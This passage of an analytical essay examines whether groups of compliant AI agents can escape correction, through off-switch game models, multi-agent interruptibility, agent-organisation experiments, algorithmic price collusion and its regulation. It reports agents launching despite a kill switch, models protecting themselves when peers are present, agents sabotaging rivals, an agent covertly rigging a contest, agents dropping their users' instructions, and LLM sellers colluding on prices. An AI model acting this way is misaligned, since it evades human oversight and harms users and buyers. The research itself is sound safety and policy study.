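Its mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. If the two values are independent, its variance is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the limit is 0.32/2 = 0.16. The mean is more than twice the limit, so agent 1 launches too. Agent 2's campaign gets 60 percent of the budget, and the same calculation gives a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36. Agent 2 therefore also launches if agent 1 does.

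Sharing the budget lowers the uncertainty more than the stakes. Agent 1's launch now moves only 40 percent of the money. Its expected gain falls from 0.48 to 0.384, while the variance falls from 1 to 0.32. The manager's veto is worth less to agent 1 because there is less for her to correct, and because she makes more mistakes when her options differ little.

The table shows what each agent expects from every combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

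| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. That leaves agent 2 with 0.03, which it can raise to 0.10 by launching too. Neither agent then gains by switching, because going back to waiting alone would drop agent 1 to −0.18 or agent 2 to 0.03. In each of the other eight combinations, at least one agent would gain by switching, so both launching is the only equilibrium. Yet both agents expect less from it than if they both waited. Waiting is agent 1's best choice only in the right-hand column, and testing agent 1 on its own would put it in that column.

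The example also works with beliefs further from the limit. If the agents' estimates are *m* and −*m* instead of 0.48 and −0.48, each waits when alone as long as *m* is no more than 0.5. But agent 1 launches in response to agent 2 once *m* exceeds 0.2, and agent 2 launches in response to agent 1 once *m* exceeds 0.3. So both launching is an equilibrium for every *m* between 0.3 and 0.5, although at the lower values both waiting may be an equilibrium too. The example does need the shared budget, though. With separate budgets and the original beliefs, if agent 2 launched, agent 1 would expect 0.01 from waiting and zero from acting, so it would wait.

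### What the theorem supports

In the advertising example, acting means launching a campaign in defiance of the manager's kill switch. Both agents do this in equilibrium, so neither complies. The example therefore supports the weak claim, that AIs that defer when alone may not defer alongside other AIs, but not the strong one.

The theorem shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't establish how common it is among real AIs. Language models don't have an explicit μ and σ for each action, and nobody has shown that they weigh an overseer's veto in this way. The theorem's model also leaves out much of what real agents could do to avoid the failure.

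One omission is that the agents don't learn from their disagreement. They know each other's beliefs and want the same thing, so agent 1 knows that the other agent has reached the opposite view of both campaigns, and a sensible agent would ask why. If the two pooled their evidence and arrived at the same middling estimate for both campaigns, the marginal contribution would have a mean of zero and each would wait if the other launched.

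The same two agents can also be safe or unsafe depending on which one chooses first. Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 can see the choice. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 does best to wait too, and agent 1 gets 0.39. If agent 1 launches, so does agent 2, and agent 1 gets −0.10. Agent 1 therefore waits, and the manager stays in charge. If agent 2 chooses first, it can expect agent 1 to launch whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 launches and the manager loses control.

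Communication alone wouldn't fix the example. Each agent would like both to wait, but agent 1 would still gain 0.02 by breaking a promise to wait, so it would need some way to bind itself. In other games a promise is enough. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries' AI systems that detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each side gets 6 if both wait for human guidance and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and each AI does best to wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above one in three. A reliable hotline might therefore be enough to get both to wait.

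Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had studied a similar game with a stricter definition of corrigibility. They call a game corrigible only if it has a single equilibrium, in which both agents ask the human. They too point out that two agents can conflict even if both want exactly what the human wants, because they may disagree about what that is. In some cases, they found that an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. The opposite happens in the single-agent game, so intuitions from that game are a poor guide to what two agents will do.

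Agrawal and colleagues leave the case of several humans with different interests for later work and expect it to be harder. This case is also more common in a market, where each agent has its own owner.

There is some direct evidence that the presence of other AIs changes how an AI responds to shutdown, though it comes from models that already resisted on their own. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models and found that they protected themselves more strongly when another model was present.

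### Interrupting agents that learn

The off-switch game takes the agents' beliefs as given, but agents that learn from experience raise a different problem because they can learn from being interrupted. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues illustrate this problem in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars receive rewards for reaching their destinations quickly and a penalty for following too closely.

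Adam often takes control of his car to brake, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car learns to stay close, since the small penalty for doing so is less than what it loses when Adam brakes. One day there is snow on the road and Adam wants to slow down, but he no longer dares to, even though his car would obey him at once if he braked.

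This example is closer to the strong claim than anything in the off-switch game. Both cars accept every command from their passengers, but Adam can no longer use his brake because braking has become too dangerous. The example is imperfect because Bob's car is driving closer than it should. Still, checking whether Adam's car responds to the pedal would not reveal the problem.

Orseau and Armstrong had defined *safe interruptibility* for a single learner in 2016. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning what would be best without them. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car such a learning method would not solve Adam's problem, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. They propose a definition for groups that has two requirements. Despite interruptions, the agents must keep trying every action in every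 situation indefinitely, and what an agent learns from a given action in a given situation must not depend on how often any agent is interrupted.

Whether a group meets this definition depends on what its members can observe. A *joint-action learner* observes what every agent did and estimates the value of each combination of actions. An *independent learner* tracks only its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners using a standard method called Q-learning can meet the definition if they keep exploring. They also prove that independent learners using the same method can fail to meet it.

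The counterexample is a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose agent B currently prefers 1 but chooses at random on a fifth of its turns, so it plays 0 on a tenth of them. When agent A plays 0, it therefore earns a point a tenth of the time. If an overseer interrupts B on half its turns and makes it play 1, A's success rate with 0 falls to a twentieth. A can't see why, so it learns that 0 is a worse choice than it really is. A joint-action learner would not make this mistake, because it would record that two zeros earn a point, however rarely they occur together.

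The proposed fix is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have all of them discard the interrupted steps from their training. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this restores safe interruptibility for independent learners. In the example, Bob's car would have to receive a signal whenever Adam took the wheel and exclude that step from its training. This is easy to arrange if one company trains both cars, but harder if rivals do, because they would have to share records of every human intervention and discard data that could make their own products faster.

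The proofs cover agents that store their estimates in a table, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks for future work. Their definition also allows interruptions to push a group towards one of several stable outcomes. The definition protects only what the agents learn from each step, so it would not help Adam if Bob's car had some other reason to follow closely.

### Organisations of AI agents

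Experiments on groups of language-model agents have mostly tested whether a group behaves as well as its members would alone, not whether anyone can shut it down. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, made the largest comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations" made up of copies of the same model in different roles.

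Each of the twelve tasks involved a conflict between business goals and ethics. In ten, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client, in scenarios the researchers built from cases brought by US federal agencies. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from borrowers who often paid late fees. In the other two, a software team had to build either a news recommender, where false stories drew the most views, or a system for treating sepsis patients on a tight budget. Shen and colleagues ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Another AI graded the consulting proposals against the published principles that Anthropic uses in training.

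With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. On a seven-point ethics scale for the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned full marks, but excluding all refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organisations 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

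The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, dividing up the work left many agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, and these agents seldom considered whether the whole plan was ethical. Single agents, which saw the entire problem, always considered this. Second, the teams and the single agents chose different designs. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 software teams used a language model without such safeguards.

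The other reason is more relevant to oversight. When some agents in a consultancy refused to take part or raised objections, the rest stopped emailing them and carried on. An agent that refuses in effect suspends itself, and the organisation replaced its contribution much as the four wholesalers replaced the one that the regulator had suspended. Each agent was looking for colleagues who would help with its task, so the objectors could be left out without any agent deciding to silence them.

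Reviewers did little to correct this. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an evaluation method that maximised misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had built a more balanced system but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

The ethics gap between single agents and teams varies with the model and the task. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the later Claude Opus 4.5, the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task because single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount. The researchers found no general gap with two OpenAI models, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its colleagues properly formatted emails. Changing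 the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 randomly generated consultancies.

In two of the three settings that Shen and colleagues studied, a better model nearly closed the gap without any change to the organisation. This complicates the argument of *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper which holds that improving the individual models is the wrong remedy. Its evidence is that reordering the same roles, with every agent under the same instructions, caused large swings in the outcome. Order may well matter that much in some systems.

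A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), looked at why cooperative and individually aligned agents drop safety goals. Developers train agents to keep to their assigned tasks, which is usually wise because an agent that takes the initiative outside its role can do damage. But a team may neglect a goal that is not part of any agent's role. The paper suggests telling agents about the whole system's safety goals and giving them authority to pursue those goals. Agents could then do some of what the human buyer in the fertiliser market might have done, but they would be less predictable to whoever manages them.

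None of these experiments tested an attempt to stop an organisation. A user who disliked what the consultancy was writing could have ended the whole run with one command. But the study does show that one member's refusal does little to stop a group, so a developer can't count on a well-behaved minority to halt it.

### Similar agents and conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests in which the agents had less structure and sometimes no common goal. The agents tended to act alike. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When a group of agents could each create anything they liked, more than half made one of two kinds of program. Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other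 at the same time, and agents in a separate pricing experiment quickly colluded.

Similar agents replace a lost member of their group faster. If one model ran all four of the remaining buyers in the fertiliser market, they would probably notice the dip in price at the same time and respond in the same way. More varied buyers might include one that held back. Anthropic expects agents in real use to differ more than those in its tests, because they will have different developers and histories, but still to resemble one another more than people would.

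In another test, the agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Each agent was doing its assigned work and could reasonably try to get ahead by asking more often, but together their requests made the system nearly useless.

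This experiment comes closest to a harmful system of obedient agents, though Anthropic reports no attempt to intervene in it. By a rough calculation, if an overseer had shut down half the agents and the rest had kept asking at the same rate, the system would still have received 1.2 million requests. Limiting how often each agent could ask would have worked much better, and would have been simple because one operator ran the queue. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on such rules, but says that the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions.

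Groups also made poor use of what only one member knew. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while those favouring the right one were scattered among them. Over 400 trials per model, groups running the company's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In a system that nobody oversees as a whole, a warning sign may well reach only one agent, and most of these groups would have overlooked it.

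In the last test, the agents had conflicting instructions. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own.

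How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Agents running the most capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't reliably bring restraint. Agents that would have done their jobs harmlessly alone became destructive around other agents. This fits the pattern of the weak claim, although the trigger was a clash of instructions and no one was trying to switch the agents off.

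Agents can also reach a truce without involving the people they work for. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version of the software performed best. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and it won. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents had decided among themselves which user's request would be met.

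## What does price-setting by algorithms show?

The agents that held a contest over the rewritten software agreed on an arrangement that came at the expense of the losers' users. Pricing programs can likewise reach an arrangement at buyers' expense, even without exchanging messages. Each seller's program follows a lawful instruction to earn as much as it can, yet prices settle at a *supracompetitive* level, meaning above what independent competition would produce. Economists have simulated such markets, forced one program to change its price, and recorded how the other responded. These experiments are the nearest thing to a controlled test of system-level resistance.

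### How a high price holds without an agreement

The usual model is *Bertrand competition*, in which sellers choose their prices at the same time and buyers then decide whom to buy from. If the goods are identical, everyone buys from the cheapest seller, so the sellers undercut one another until the price is barely above cost. If the goods differ a little, some buyers will pay more for the one they prefer, so the undercutting stops at a higher price.

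Suppose two sellers have 100 potential customers between them, and each unit costs the seller $1. With the demand formula that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices and the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. If both sellers charge $1.47, each sells 47 units and earns about $22, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price. This is the competitive benchmark. A single owner of both businesses would charge $1.93, and each business would then sell 36 units and earn about $34. This is the monopoly benchmark.

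If the sellers competed only once, the monopoly price would not hold. A seller that cut its price to $1.66 while its rival stayed at $1.93 would sell 62 units and make a profit of $41, and the rival would make $20. But sellers usually compete again. If the cut leads both to charge $1.47 for just one round, the seller that cut its price gains $7 in the first round and loses $12 in the next, compared with what it would have made had both stayed at $1.93.

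A seller that expects this response, and cares enough about the next round, will not cut its price, and neither will its rival, for the same reason. Economists call this *tacit collusion* because the sellers have made no explicit agreement. It also requires sellers to see each other's prices soon enough to react. Software helps them react quickly, and the faster a rival matches a price cut, the less a seller can gain by making one.

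### Forcing one algorithm to cut its price

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs would discover such strategies by themselves. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method also used in the work on interrupting agents. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round, so it could face 225 situations. It kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation, and after each round it updated only the estimate for the price it had just tried in that situation. At first it chose prices at random, then did so less and less often.

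Nobody told the pricing programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Across a wide range of settings, they still earned between 70 and 90 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring over competitive pricing.

High prices might only mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues also ran programs that had no memory, and so could not retaliate, and programs that gave no weight to the future, and so had no reason to. Both kinds priced close to the competitive level. The researchers then took pairs that had settled on a high price, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and let it set its own price again afterward.

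When one program was forced to cut its price, the other retaliated. In pairs that had settled on $1.78, it cut its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly $1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The first program, once it regained control of its price, also priced low, though slightly above its rival on average. Both then raised their prices step by step, and prices had usually recovered after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut earned less profit than if it had never cut, typically 3 or 4 percent less. After a small forced cut, both programs went even lower in the next round before recovering, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

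If we treat the researchers as a regulator, this is a clear example of the strong claim. The forced program charged the price imposed on it and both programs did what they were built to do, yet the correction disappeared within a few rounds.

The market returned to its high price because the intervention was short and the corrected seller could then raise its price again. Forcing the cut for five rounds gave a similar pattern, but a permanent order could work much better. If a regulator held one of the two sellers at $1.47, the other's most profitable price would also be $1.47, and the whole market would become competitive. In the short run, buyers did better than a regulator would have predicted because the rival cut its price too, so leakage was below zero over those few rounds.

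The experiment's pace was also far from that of a real market. At one typical setting, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if prices changed hourly, although prices began to rise much earlier. Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The programs captured 85 percent of the extra profit with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

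### Petrol stations

Germany publishes petrol prices for each station, so pricing software can track every rival and economists can study how the software behaves. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after this software became widely available in Germany in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so the researchers looked for stations that changed abruptly, within four weeks, in at least two of four ways: how often they changed prices, how fast they responded to rivals, how they reacted to crude oil prices, and how they reacted to local weather. About a fifth of stations met this test.

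Stations that adopt software may also differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To isolate the software's effect, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it. A head office that helps pay for software pushes its stations to adopt it regardless of local market conditions.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report that adopting the software raised profit margins by roughly 15 percent on average. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and they were then almost 40 percent higher than in areas where none had. There was no such rise at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not simply set prices more effectively. Where all stations had adopted it, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its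 own price, but no more likely to follow a rival's increase.

This looks much like what the Q-learning programs did after a forced cut. But Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company behaved anticompetitively, and they could not observe which program each station used. If neighbouring stations bought the same program, its supplier might have been coordinating them.

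*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) draws on data showing which software Swedish stations used between 2021 and 2023. Margins were on average somewhat lower at stations using AI, though their prices were relatively high during the afternoon peak. Only a handful of stations used AI, so few of them can have faced only rivals that used it too, which was the condition under which German margins rose. The Swedish result therefore counts against the idea that AI pricing raises prices wherever it appears, but it provides little evidence about markets where every station uses AI.

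### Language-model agents

A language model doesn't need 850,000 rounds of practice, because it has already been trained on text about business and competition. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes and repeats an experiment in which Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, using one of two wordings. In the first, they told it to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and in the second, they encouraged it to explore and mentioned that a lower price can sell more units.

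Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, sometimes even above the monopoly benchmark, and agents given that wording wrote more often about avoiding a price war. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's notes, and reran the next step. The agent then chose a higher price.

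Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got weaker results. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76 percent of runs with the first wording, but in only 29 percent with the second. A business owner could choose either wording without suspecting that it would affect competition.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a pricing experiment with between three and eight agents, all paying the same wholesale price. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. This is ordinary price-fixing, which would be illegal for human sellers, so it does not show what compliant agents do. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but gives no comparison with the competitive price. Sellers with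 identical products and costs would also end up charging the same price if they competed fiercely.

How a company connects a model to its pricing system can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where the goods are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer, so high prices are especially hard to maintain. They first paired seven standard learning programs (none of them Q-learning) in all 28 combinations. After ten million rounds, 25 of the markets reached roughly competitive prices. Calvano's result therefore does not extend to learning programs in general.

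Language-model agents in the same market reached different prices depending on how they were set up. In one arrangement, the agent set a price every round after reading the full record of past prices, including its rival's. Two such agents kept prices high. In another, the agent received a summary of its own profits every 25 rounds and gave a probability for each possible price, and a simple program then drew prices using those probabilities. Two of these agents moved towards competitive prices. In some markets that mixed arrangements, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it in a cycle, with both staying above cost. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt could not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

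### When high prices don't hold

In most of these experiments, the competing sellers are nearly identical, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers one feature at a time, using agents built mainly on the model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, while a short-sighted one pursued immediate profit.

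| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
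| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results are a serious objection to the claim that pricing agents will generally keep prices high. A short-sighted rival can't credibly threaten to punish a price cut, because punishing costs it money now, and a rival that can't see the cut won't punish it at all. Many real markets combine several such differences and have more than four sellers, so a regulator may have nothing to correct in them.

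In the table, three agents did better than two, perhaps partly because the competitive price is lower with three sellers, which leaves more room to price above it. The pairings with Q-learning programs ran for only 1,000 rounds, far fewer than Calvano's programs needed to settle. The drop between three and four sellers may be due to the model as much as to the number of sellers.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested cheap models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices rose so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

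Mixing the models did not lower collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. No market settled on a price when two of its four sellers were GPT, though unsettled prices can still be high.

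Pricing software can also push prices down. According to Fisher (2025), defenders of the software point to evidence that landlords who use it cut rents more readily in a downturn. In some economic models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand.

### The law when nobody agreed

Competition authorities look for communication between sellers, such as a meeting or an email. According to Clark and Ershov, authorities do this because it is difficult to prove that collusion caused a high price, and because the rule people follow when they coordinate exists only in their heads. Tacit collusion between programs leaves no communication to find. In most countries, a company that independently adopts a pricing program breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result. Each seller can truthfully tell a court that it chose its own prices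 in response to public information.

Some economists want authorities to ban particular pricing rules, since a program's rules are written in its code. An authority could also use the forced-cut experiment as an inspection, simulating a rival's price cut before a program is used and flagging the program if it responds with punishment. In 2018 Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if stronger evidence emerged, companies caught in anticompetitive conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed, and the law might also cover the software's suppliers.

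Language models make these ideas harder to apply. They contain no line of code for punishing a price cut, and a test against one rival may not predict what happens against another. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and concluded that monitoring the models' stated reasoning cannot guard against collusion by itself. It is also hard to decide whom to penalize. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that led prices up earned less than the two other collusive models that followed it, so penalizing the leader would spare the sellers that profited most.

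The best-known American case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. RealPage denies any wrongdoing. Such conduct is easier to prosecute than tacit collusion because the shared data links the competitors. But if the allegations are right, the companies involved were breaking the law, so the case is weak evidence about systems whose parts all comply.

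The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, under which RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). The settlement is meant to keep competitively sensitive information out of the software's rent-setting, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, or train its models on data from active leases. According to the trade publication Connect CRE, it must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, may not model local effects below the state level, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The court approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary.

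The settlement lets landlords keep using the software but changes what data it uses. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could continue mostly as before.

Private claims secured more money. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). States are also pursuing claims. The landlord LivCor agreed in June 2026 to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). In September a group of states urged the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had settled their claims too (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

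Some states have also passed laws on pricing algorithms. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners. The same month, California extended its antitrust law to ban using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing other companies into adopting an algorithm's recommended prices. Both laws target sellers that share a program or data, so they would probably not cover competitors whose separate agents each watch public prices.

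### Which remedies work?

Some experimental evidence supports limiting the data that pricing agents receive. When Keppo and colleagues gave one agent less information about its rival's prices, the price fell from 22 to 7 percent above the competitive level. They see this as support for the theory behind the RealPage case.

A real intervention on one seller had the opposite effect and weakened price competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studied petrol retailers that had shared detailed, frequent price data until an antitrust case ended in a settlement. Afterwards, one retailer lost access to its rivals' data while the others kept theirs. Byrne and colleagues explain that a retailer that cannot see its rivals' moves is in effect committed to its own price, and that this led to higher margins. Leakage was above one, because the rest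 of the market more than cancelled the settlement's intended effect. The RealPage settlement is less exposed to this problem in one respect, because it restricts the data for everyone who uses the software.

Diversity among algorithms is a less dependable remedy. It worked when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, failed when they paired a large model with a small one, and made no difference on average in Lee's markets. A regulator that required sellers to get their algorithms from different suppliers might break up collusion, or might introduce a model that leads the other sellers to raise their prices.

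Telling agents not to collude does little by itself. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with enforcement in a *Cournot* market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two sellers each offered several products and could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements, with six pairings of models, and graded how collusive each run was.

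With no rules, the average grade was 3.1, and half the runs showed severe collusion. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions did not reliably improve the results. The third arrangement had a public rulebook that stated the penalties for specific conduct and how a seller could return to good standing. One program checked market results for signs of coordination, and another applied the penalties. Neither changed the agents' decisions directly. Under this arrangement, the average grade fell to 1.8, and severe collusion fell to 5 of 90 runs (5.6 percent).

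Garra found a similar ranking in his two-seller market. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive benchmark. Charging the sellers expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the benchmark. For example, if a seller faces triple damages and a one-in-five chance of being caught, each dollar of overcharge costs it 60 cents on average. Adding a third seller that took customers from the other two had the strongest effect.

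The measures that worked best in these two studies changed how profitable collusion was, or who was in the market, and they applied to every seller at once. Enforcement was also easier than it would be for a real authority, because the enforcement programs could monitor the whole market, the researchers knew what competitive behaviour would look like, and no seller could move abroad or challenge a penalty in court.

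### Correcting one seller at a time

Suppose four online shops sell wood pellets for heating, which cost them $10 a bag. Each shop has an AI agent set its prices and tells it to maximise long-run profit, obey the law and never contact a competitor. The figures below come from Lee's demand formula, with prices multiplied by ten and 1,000 potential customers a week. Competition would bring the price to $13.30, but the agents have settled at $17.50. Each shop earns about $1,720 a week, and the market is roughly as collusive as Lee's Claude and Gemini markets.

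No agent has a reason to cut its price. The most profitable cut, to $14.70, would bring in about $2,240 in the first week, a gain of $520. If the other shops then retaliated, and all four charged $13.30 for just one week, the shop that made the cut would lose about $900.

A regulator notices the high margins but finds no agreement to prosecute. It can still correct individual sellers, so it orders shop A to charge $13.30 for four weeks and to replace its pricing agent. A complies the same day, and 614 of the 1,000 customers buy from it. Profit at each of the other shops halves to $860. B's agent calculates that cutting its price to $13.90 would raise its profit to about $1,380, and the agents at C and D make the same calculation. Within days all four shops are charging close to $13.30. The regulator reports that correcting one seller has fixed the market.

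The order expires at the end of week four. A's new agent has the same instructions as the old one, and it tries $14. The other agents follow, because every shop earns more at $14 than at $13.30 as long as nobody undercuts. More small increases succeed in the same way, and by the end of week ten the price is $17.50 again.

By week 27 the regulator has prepared a case against B. B obeys its order as promptly as A did, and the price falls, but six weeks after the order ends the price is back at $17.50. The same happens with C and then with D. After two years every shop has complied with an order and has a new agent, but the price is where it started. In each half-year the price is $13.30 for four weeks, rises for six and stays at $17.50 for sixteen, averaging about $16.40. The four orders therefore remove only about a quarter of the $4.20 overcharge.

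The price might not have recovered if one agent had been short-sighted or a fifth shop had opened. The regulator could also have done better by making the order on A permanent. The other three shops would then lose money by charging more than about $15.50, even if they coordinated perfectly, because too many of their customers would go to A. But the regulator would have to track A's costs indefinitely. Making all four shops pay damages in proportion to the overcharge might lower the price further, but the regulator would need a law that penalises high prices even when nobody has agreed to them.

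## What do flash crashes show?

In a *flash crash*, prices collapse and mostly recover within minutes, before anyone has time to decide what to do. The regulator in the wood-pellet market, by contrast, had weeks to watch prices creep back up. The best-documented flash crash happened on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Most of the trading programs involved were doing what their owners had built them to do, so the crash is a real example of compliant programs causing harm together, but it doesn't illustrate resistance well because prices began to recover after trading paused for just five seconds.

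### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the report's summary. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that traders use to bet on the S&P 500 share index or insure against a fall in it. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

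At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using manual orders and programs that took account of price and time. This time it took about 20 minutes.

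Volume is a poor guide to how many contracts people want to buy, because the same contract can change hands many times. Suppose that other business comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times before it reaches someone who means to keep it. The program's sales per minute, *S*, then settle where

*S* = 0.09 × (20,000 + *kS*)

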